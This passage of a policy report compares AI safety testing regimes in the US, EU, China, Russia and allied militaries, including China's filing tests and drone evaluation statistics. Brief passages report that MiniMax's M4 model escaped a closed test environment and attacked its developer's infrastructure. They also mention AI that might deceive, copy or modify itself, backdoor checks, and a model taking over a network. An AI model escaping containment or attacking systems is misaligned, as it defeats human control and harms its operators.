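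Supporters of preemption, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, complain of a patchwork of state rules, and they have a point about AI in general, since states have introduced hundreds of bills. The patchwork is much smaller for frontier models because New York copied most of California's text, so one set of documents should satisfy most of both laws. A better argument for federal law is that states cannot run classified tests or call on the NSA. That is a reason to add a federal regulator, which doesn't require removing the state ones.

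The harm from preemption would depend on what replaced the state laws. Under the July bill, Illinois would have lost its rule on outside evaluation, and only the largest developers would have faced a comparable federal rule. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, none of which would now override stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help these bills, but the president, who has demanded preemption for more than a year, would still have to sign any of them.

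### Does Europe's statute produce better evidence?

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, thinks Europe has the better method. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, he describes starting with a specific threat, such as a biological attack, using historical data to estimate the danger, and then measuring how much AI adds to it. The EU also wants several independent checks and encourages researchers to publish their methods, while the United States relies mainly on standards from inside the industry. Canal is not neutral, since he sells evaluations and advised the EU and British governments on their approaches, but the method is sound because it links a test score to a harm.

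Whether the statute delivers this in practice is less certain. The AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025 for all its work, which ranges from promoting European AI to enforcing the Act. That year it also advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with safety testing. It has to recruit from the same small pool as everyone else. Canal has seen British government testers resign at short notice to join OpenAI, and the Commission can't match OpenAI's salaries either.

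Most of the evidence that reaches the AI Office also comes from the developers, who choose the risk levels, run or commission the tests and write the reports. Two assessments cited by CSIS give little reason for confidence in their record. In a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A tracker of the voluntary promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024 gave Anthropic a B minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both assessments come from critics of the industry and predate the Commission's enforcement powers. Companies may report more carefully when a false report could cost them hundreds of millions of euros.

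The public sees little of this material. Under the Code, a developer publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and the full report stays with the AI Office. California requires less but makes companies publish it, so outside researchers can look for mistakes. The most useful public evidence on a frontier model in late 2026 was UK AISI's report on Zero Energy, which depended on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation rather than on either set of rules.

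Skilled testers with good access can therefore produce better evidence than a legal duty without them. But developers are most willing to cooperate voluntarily when they expect a good result. If OpenAI had refused to let UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute could only have complained, whereas the Commission could have demanded access and fined the company for refusing.

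## How China and Russia approve AI services

A developer can release a frontier model in the EU without waiting for approval, but in mainland China a company that has built its own chatbot must satisfy the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before releasing it. Most of the required testing concerns the content of the chatbot's answers and reveals much less about what a capable model could help someone do.

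### From a finished model to a filing number

China's interim measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise, this generally covers all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024.

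The company normally completes two procedures, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing". It first files its algorithm with the national CAC under rules originally written for recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video. This step is largely a formality. It then files the generative AI service through CAC's provincial office, a much harder step. An app that only calls a model somebody else has already filed needs only a simpler local registration.

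For the harder filing, the company submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It must also give the provincial regulator test accounts, so that officials or agencies they hire can test the model's answers before launch. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes repeatedly.

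One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, though some may be stuck in this cycle for a long time. CAC doesn't publish which models it rejects or what it tests. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward documents to the national CAC. Procedures changed every few months in 2024, so some of these details may be out of date.

According to a commercial guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, a filing takes three to six months and a local registration takes two to three. Beijing officials reported an average filing time of two months in February 2026, after they began guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had a reason to advertise its speed, and the average may leave out the months a company spends preparing.

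The number of filed services has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Cyberspace Administration registration of generative AI services* gives 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, plus 955 locally registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed the filing, more than two a day. At that rate, CAC could not give each new service anything like the attention UK AISI gave its Zero Energy test.

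Once its service is online, the company must display the model's name and filing number, and supervision continues. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang as saying that many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. Sheehan's description fits the lawyers' accounts better. The filing works as a licence if a company needs the regulator's acceptance to launch and the regulator can withhold it indefinitely.

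### The questions and the pass marks

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the assessment in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same 31 risks and nearly all the same numbers.

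| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
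| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in, for example, medical services | 20 |

The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. The minimums in the table add up to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions, so the company can divide the other 870 among the risks as it likes.

It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions to answer have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. Without them, a chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss China at all.

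The assessor then draws random samples. The table gives the 2025 version.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90 percent acceptable |
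| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

A company may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body. Under the 2024 document, an in-house report needed three signatures, including the legal representative's, so a named person was answerable for it. A company could also report that it only "partially" met the requirements if it explained how it would meet the rest. Officials could therefore decide whether to accept an application that missed a pass mark.

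A company that writes the test questions and grades the answers can make the test easy to pass. The main safeguard is the regulator's test accounts, but outsiders can't judge how well officials use them.

### What 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 show

Suppose people check 1,000 answers and find exactly 900 acceptable, which is just enough to pass. The usual approximation for a 95 percent confidence interval gives

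0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.019.

The model's true rate of acceptable answers is probably between about 88 and 92 percent. A model with a true rate of 89 percent, below the pass mark, would still pass a sample of this size about one time in six. The company would need about 918 acceptable answers for the lower end of the interval to reach 90 percent. Even then, the result would apply only to questions like those in the company's own question bank.

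An average can also hide complete failure on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 20 on invasion of privacy, about ten of them will appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that gets all ten wrong loses only one percentage point.

Assessors learn almost nothing about a model's dangerous capabilities from the result. None of the 31 risks specifically covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking or escape from human control. An assessor could count instructions for a nerve agent as harm to health, but the standard does not require a question about nerve agents. A model that correctly refused such a question might still have the knowledge. The assessor asks the chatbot questions but does not give it hacking tools and hours to use them. A model could therefore pass without anyone discovering that it can take over the Zero Energy network.

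A 90 percent pass mark makes some sense for content, because one offensive or inaccurate answer usually does limited harm. It would be far too low for testing whether a service refuses to help with a biological weapon, because a single success in getting that help could be catastrophic.

A general clause in the 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The clause had no test questions or pass mark, and the 2025 standard dropped the chapter that contained it. The 2025 standard does require regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

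### Who could test for severe risks

CAC is well placed to control content. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out. Other agencies have their own parts of AI policy:

- The industry ministry, MIIT, handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and infrastructure.
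- The science ministry funds research.
- The ministries of public security and state security deal with cybercrime and intelligence.
- The foreign ministry represents China in international talks on AI.

The Asia Society concludes that no Chinese body has both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. It sees a similar gap in the United States, but Chinese technical bodies do not appear to work as closely with developers and security specialists as CAISI does.

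The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of existing organisations, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the research academy CAICT and an institute at Tsinghua University. People often describe it as China's AI safety institute, but it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. A foreign government can use it to reach Chinese experts, but it is not a counterpart to UK AISI.

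Chinese authorities have started to build another safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the project addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Monitoring of severe risks is further along outside government, at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation that has no power to stop a release. It tracks more than 80 models from 16 companies for hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026).

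### Guidance, plans and promises

TC260 addresses severe risks more in its guidance than in its tests. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (September 2025) covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for hacking and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it introduced a system for grading risks. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, warning that models are beginning to improve themselves and that people may be unable to predict or control the pace. Version 3.0 also includes a risk management framework for AI agents. These documents show that officials take the dangers seriously, but they are not laws, and a company can complete its filing without proving that it followed them.

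Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and brought AI into that law for the first time. They commit the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. They give later regulations a firmer legal basis but don't require any particular test of a frontier model.

China is moving faster on agents. In May 2026, CAC and two other agencies issued policy guidance on them. In July, officials approved work on a compulsory national standard for agent safety, according to ITBear's *智能体安全强制性国家标准立项 筑牢AI产业安全防线新举措* (2026). Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) describes a new five-year plan that would refine assessment and filing for agents, models that run on phones and services that imitate human companions. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarises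 press reports of broader standards, partly intended to keep AI under human control, but gives no timetable.

Xinhua reports that experts consider a single test before launch insufficient for agents and want monitoring throughout their use. Their argument is good, because an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives after launch. The CAC already takes this approach with human-like companion services. Its April 2026 measures cover safety from deployment through upgrades to the end of the service, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

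Chinese courts may give companies a reason to test for more than the filing requires. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under a new opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers. A record of careful testing could therefore help a company defend itself after an accident.

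In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI, Huawei and other companies signed a pledge on AI safety. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese company that signed the international commitments made in Seoul earlier that year had fulfilled them, though it described compliance elsewhere as patchy too.

*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that DeepSeek published a policy in late 2026 with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax found that its M4 model could break published cryptographic schemes, escape a closed test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. It restricted some capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a limited group of Chinese research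 institutions. So at least one Chinese developer tests for severe risks and changes a release because of the results. But MiniMax chose what to withhold, and CAC's published standard would not have required it to test for any of those abilities.

### A release gate built for content

In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao (2026) argues that the testing agreements CAISI signed in May resemble a tool China already had. Both governments want to see powerful models early, because action after release may come too late. He acknowledges that China's version is closely tied to information control.

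Compliance Week suggests how China might adapt the filing if a Chinese model became as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. Government agencies and trusted institutions would test the model first. Customers would then get monitored access instead of downloadable parameters, and the filing would require real-name registration and logging. The Chinese government has begun to treat leading models as strategic assets. In August 2026 the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

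Others think that comparisons with Western safety testing are misleading. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against assuming that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging, citing the 2024 company pledge as an example. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues more bluntly that the compulsory tests exist to stop models from producing subversive statements.

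Of the 31 risks in China's written standard, 23 fall outside the "core socialist values" group, and even that group includes terrorism and pornography. But everyone with inside knowledge whom Bit Wise consulted expected content to be central to the regulator's own tests. China requires AI services to be tested before release, and on the available evidence the tests mainly cover content.

The same critical article argues that if regulators can make companies test for 31 kinds of unwanted content, they can also make them test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Regulators probably do have that power, but they would need different skills. An official can judge a political answer by reading it, but measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon takes biologists and carefully designed experiments.

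The approval process would also need to cover more than public services. A company can launch a product overseas while it waits for approval at home, and the filing rules are not aimed at models used only inside a laboratory. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of them and may never have planned to offer some of those to the public. Open-weight models are even harder to cover, because a filing controls a service in China but not copies downloaded elsewhere. The United States has almost the opposite problem, because it has a classified test for a severe risk but does not generally require developers to submit their models to it.

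### Russia's voluntary code and experimental zones

There is much less public evidence on Russia, and it does not show an equivalent of China's filing requirement for chatbots. Russia's main tool for civilian AI has been a voluntary ethics code from 2021, whose signatories include the country's largest technology companies. The code calls for developers to assess risks and keep people responsible for decisions, but it does not require them to pass a test before release.

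A 2020 law created experimental legal regimes, which are more demanding. The government can relax particular rules for a company, in a limited area and for a limited period, so that it can try, for example, driverless vehicles on public roads. Officials can then see how a product performs in actual use, which a laboratory test can't show. But each regime covers a particular activity, so a successful trial of driverless vehicles doesn't show whether a language model could help a hacker.

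The State Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, passed a bill regulating AI in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. The vote alone doesn't show that the bill requires testing or that it has become law, since the upper house and the president must also approve it. Russia has relevant expertise. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, runs a research centre on trustworthy AI, and a federal agency certifies security software for government use. But there is no well-documented Russian government evaluation of a frontier model comparable to UK AISI's reports. The security services may test models in secret.

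## How the United States and its allies test military AI

A defence ministry that buys a weapon containing AI usually sets the requirements, oversees the tests, approves the weapon and then fights with it, whereas civilian regulators judge products that other people make and use. The ministry also keeps much of the evidence secret. The U.S. Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has published unusually detailed rules for this process. They are easiest to follow through an example, such as a small armed drone with a camera and software that recognises tanks.

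### From the laboratory to the test range

In developmental testing, engineers check whether the drone meets its specification. They run the software on labelled pictures left out of its training and count its mistakes. From these results they calculate recall, the share of real tanks that the software finds, and precision, the share of its "tank" alerts that are correct.

Precision depends heavily on what share of the objects in view are targets. Suppose the software finds 90 percent of tanks and mistakes 2 percent of other vehicles for tanks. In a test with 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles, it gives 450 correct alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of about 98 percent. On a road with 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, the same software gives 9 correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so roughly two in three alerts are false.

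A change of camera angle can be just as damaging. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force program that had learned to find a missile in pictures taken at an angle. When the Air Force gave it pictures taken from almost directly above, it was correct about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Weather also affects accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the software of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main program for finding objects in military imagery, correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps.

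The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) funds JATIC, a set of open-source tools for finding such weaknesses before the drone flies. Engineers can use them to add haze or blur to test images, check whether the images resemble what the drone will see, and try patterns that an enemy might paint on a vehicle to fool the software. The office also tests language models. In a pilot on military medicine it reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and analysts probed three models and found over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

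In operational testing, ordinary troops use the drone in realistic conditions while other troops play the enemy. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) shows how a mock enemy can expose weaknesses that developers miss. Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a robot to detect people by watching Marines walk around it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the robot detected none of the eight.

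The Pentagon issued a manual for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. It directs testers to judge the software together with the people who operate it, and to continue testing as the software changes. Cost makes this difficult, because showing that errors are rare takes many flights. After thirty flights without a wrong strike, testers could be 95 percent confident only that the error rate was below about 10 percent per flight.

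Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. A major weapons programme generally can't go into full production until the director has reported on its operational tests. A cheap drone would probably not count as a major programme, so the service buying it would test it unless DOT&E chose to oversee it.

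### When the drone needs senior approval

The Department of Defense's updated Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If a soldier picks out one tank on a screen and the drone homes in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous and does not need senior approval. If the soldier tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous. A software update could therefore change the drone's legal category without visibly changing the drone.

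An autonomous version has to pass two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding.

| Stage | What officials check | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | A design that allows human judgement, limits on where and how long the drone can attack, risks to non-targets, test plans, a preliminary legal review | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
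| Testing | Performance against a resisting enemy, cybersecurity, and whether engineers can reprogram the drone quickly | The service's testers; DOT&E also approves the operational test plans of programmes it oversees |
| Before fielding | Test results, operator training, working controls for switching functions on and off, a full legal review | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
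| After fielding | Whether new software or new conditions call for more tests | The service that owns the drone, with DOT&E and the research under secretary |

None of these checks has a general pass mark. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and tells officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. It sets no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on them.

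Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. The most important are those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, provided that they fire at objects and an operator supervises them. Many counter-drone weapons would qualify. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

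The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver removes the signatures and the reviewers' checklist, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. Without the review, though, nobody at the top of the department has to confirm that the tests were adequate.

It is hard to tell how often the process has stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review each time. The department has since said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

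Congress gets more information than the public. Under recent defence acts, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of any waiver (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). These duties make it harder to use waivers without Congress knowing, but they apply only after someone has recognised that a weapon needs a review.

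In June 2026 a Pentagon official inaccurately told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by deciding where and when to launch a drone that then chooses its own targets.

The definitions of autonomous weapons also leave out software that recommends targets to a commander, no matter how rarely the commander disagrees with it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That would be an improvement, because an error in a target list can kill people just as an error in a drone can.

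### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

In May 2025 Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff from 94 to 46 and removed its contractors, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. He called the eliminated work redundant, and some of it may have been, because the services also test their own weapons. But the services want to field those weapons, and the cut left the independent office with about half as many people to check their work.

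Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 put speed first, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It told the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and created a board that can waive internal requirements that slow AI projects.

On 5 June President Trump signed a broader memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

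The memorandum also gave the defence secretary, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Officials are to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. A test range for national security AI is to follow if Congress funds it.

Observers disagree about whether the memorandum makes U.S. policy more cautious. DefenseScoop emphasises that it speeds up adoption and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it together with the June order on frontier models as a more cautious turn. The text supports both readings. However, soldiers will notice within weeks whether a new model has arrived, while weak testing may go undetected until there is an accident.

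The Pentagon is also moving quickly on drones. In September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to be partly operational by 1 October 2027. The article lists milestones for careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but none for testing.

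Congress has set a slower timetable. The defence act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to form a team under the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the team has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The framework must include performance standards and test procedures, and explain how the Pentagon can use other agencies' assessments, which could include CAISI's.

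The definition of a "major" system fits office software better than weapons. One requirement is that at least 500 people in the department use the system each year. A widely used chatbot would probably qualify, but a tank-hunting drone with a few dozen trained operators might not, even though its mistakes would be far worse.

Congress was still working on the act for 2027 in early December. The Senate committee's version would have written the senior review into law and set criteria for tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House proposed a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk.

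On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which both chambers still had to pass. The research and testing part of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has sections on regional test hubs, test corridors for small drones, and DOT&E's deputy directors and annual reports. No section title in that part mentions the senior review, so if the Senate's language survived, it is elsewhere in the bill.

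### Anthropic's refusal and the question of reliability

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, had a dispute, partly over whether current models are reliable enough for weapons. The Pentagon had awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and then asked the companies to permit use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who accepted that such weapons might prove critical to defence but said today's frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

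On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a district court blocked the measures in March. On 8 April an appeals court denied the company a stay, which the research service says undid the district court's protection.

The Pentagon reasonably objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful missions its software may serve, because elected governments, unlike software companies, are accountable for the use of force. A commander also needs to know before a battle that the supplier won't switch the software off. But Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how its model fails, and its refusal was a kind of safety warning. Neither side published a failure rate for a frontier model choosing targets, so outsiders could not judge who was right about reliability. The Pentagon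 was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about a possible future use.

NSPM-11 later settled the question of control in the government's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testing, because earlier test results become unreliable if a supplier updates a model without telling the government. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing. A company that thinks its model is unfit for a weapon can still say so, but acting on that opinion could now put its contracts at risk.

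### Passing a test and arguing a safety case

Britain puts more weight on explaining why a system is safe. Its Ministry of Defence has long required a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, for major equipment. For the tank-hunting drone, the argument might begin with the claim that it won't attack a civilian vehicle in the area where troops plan to use it. The developer would then have to support smaller claims, such as that the software rarely mistakes a lorry for a tank, that the drone can't leave the area, and that an operator can stop a wrong attack in time.

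An evaluator who tests each of these claims separately can miss failures that tend to happen together. Suppose the software mistakes a lorry for a tank once in 100 encounters, and the operator fails to stop one wrong attack in 20. If the two failures are independent, the drone attacks a lorry once in 2,000 encounters. But haze that makes the software misidentify a lorry also blurs the operator's picture. If the operator then fails to stop half of the wrong attacks, the rate rises to one in 200, ten times as high. A good safety case has to state the assumption of independence so that a reviewer can challenge it, whereas a list of tests can omit it.

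A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, which did much of the analysis, had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. A few well-chosen physical inspections might have done more good than the entire safety case. Britain responded by setting up a separate regulator for military aviation, so that someone outside the project could reject a bad safety case.

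The American system also involves more than a checklist. Directive 3000.09 refers to a military safety standard under which engineers rank hazards by severity and likelihood. The greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. The senior review also resembles a safety case, since its members must be satisfied that the design, tests, training and legal advice fit together. The main difference is that a British developer must set out the argument in a single document that a reviewer can challenge.

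JSP 936, the British ministry's policy on dependable AI, has applied this approach to AI since November 2024. It covers a system's whole life, from planning and data to testing and use, and requires each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for AI. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, points out that JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider doctrine refers to "meaningful human control". A project team could meet the first, weaker standard without meeting the second. Like its American counterpart, the policy sets no maximum error rate for a weapon.

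### NATO, France, Australia and Japan

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Its Data and AI Review Board, on which every member has a seat, is responsible for putting them into practice. In early 2023 the board began work on a certification standard that it hoped to finish that year. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still called for a shared testing system across the alliance. The board cannot approve or ban a member's weapon, so a drone that Britain clears and sends to Poland has no NATO certification.

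NATO faces the same pressure as Washington to buy quickly. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven for its military headquarters, signing the contract only six months after defining what it needed. It called this one of the fastest purchases in its history but published no accuracy figures.

France rules out some weapons before testing begins. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. The procurement agency, the DGA, buys equipment and tests it in its own centres, which gives the testers deep technical knowledge but little independence from the buyers.

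Japan has published the clearest sequence of reviews. Guidelines issued by its defence procurement agency in June 2025 sort equipment under development by risk. Projects in which AI could affect the use of destructive force go through a legal and policy review, then a technical review of reliability, transparency and human responsibility. A weapon that could kill without human involvement would fail the legal and policy review, however accurate it was. The guidelines apply to research and development, so they cover less of what happens once troops have the equipment.

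Australia applies a series of controls throughout a weapon's life, including the legal review of new weapons required by a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Britain, France and Japan have accepted the same treaty duty. The United States has not ratified the treaty but reviews weapons under its own policy. Legal reviewers assess whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, and they need test data to do this for an AI weapon. The Cove describes Australia's position in international talks as permissive in form and notes that Australia did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

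Australia, Britain and the United States have also tested military AI together under AUKUS, their defence technology partnership. In April 2023, more than 70 people took part in a trial at Upavon, in southern England, in which drones and ground vehicles worked together to find and track military targets. The three countries' teams exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in the air. In a second trial, in Australia later that year, the teams attacked the communications and navigation of robotic vehicles to see whether the vehicles could continue their missions.

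The governments announced both trials as successes but published no error rates. Retraining a model in flight creates a problem for assurance, because the retrained model is not the one that testers approved. American rules require new tests after a change, to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. If an enemy changes its camouflage every week, testers will have to automate much of this retesting or accept that some updates go into combat with little testing.

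Audits add little to the public evidence. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in June 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, although it was already buying a lot of it. A January 2022 report by the Pentagon's inspector general examined how officials managed the contracts for Project Maven, but not how often the software was right.

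### Why the EU's AI Act leaves out armies

The EU's AI Act governs civilian AI in several NATO countries, but it exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments did not want the EU inspecting their weapons. According to the Act's preamble, public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force.

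The legal argument is strong, but it leaves a practical gap. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilians but does not specify how many test flights a drone needs or who should check the results. European companies can therefore face detailed EU rules for software that screens job applicants but none for software that selects targets. The exemption ends if someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily. An army drone that helps police search for a missing hiker could then come under the Act, and its maker might have to produce documents that were not required for military use.

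### Whether speed makes soldiers safer

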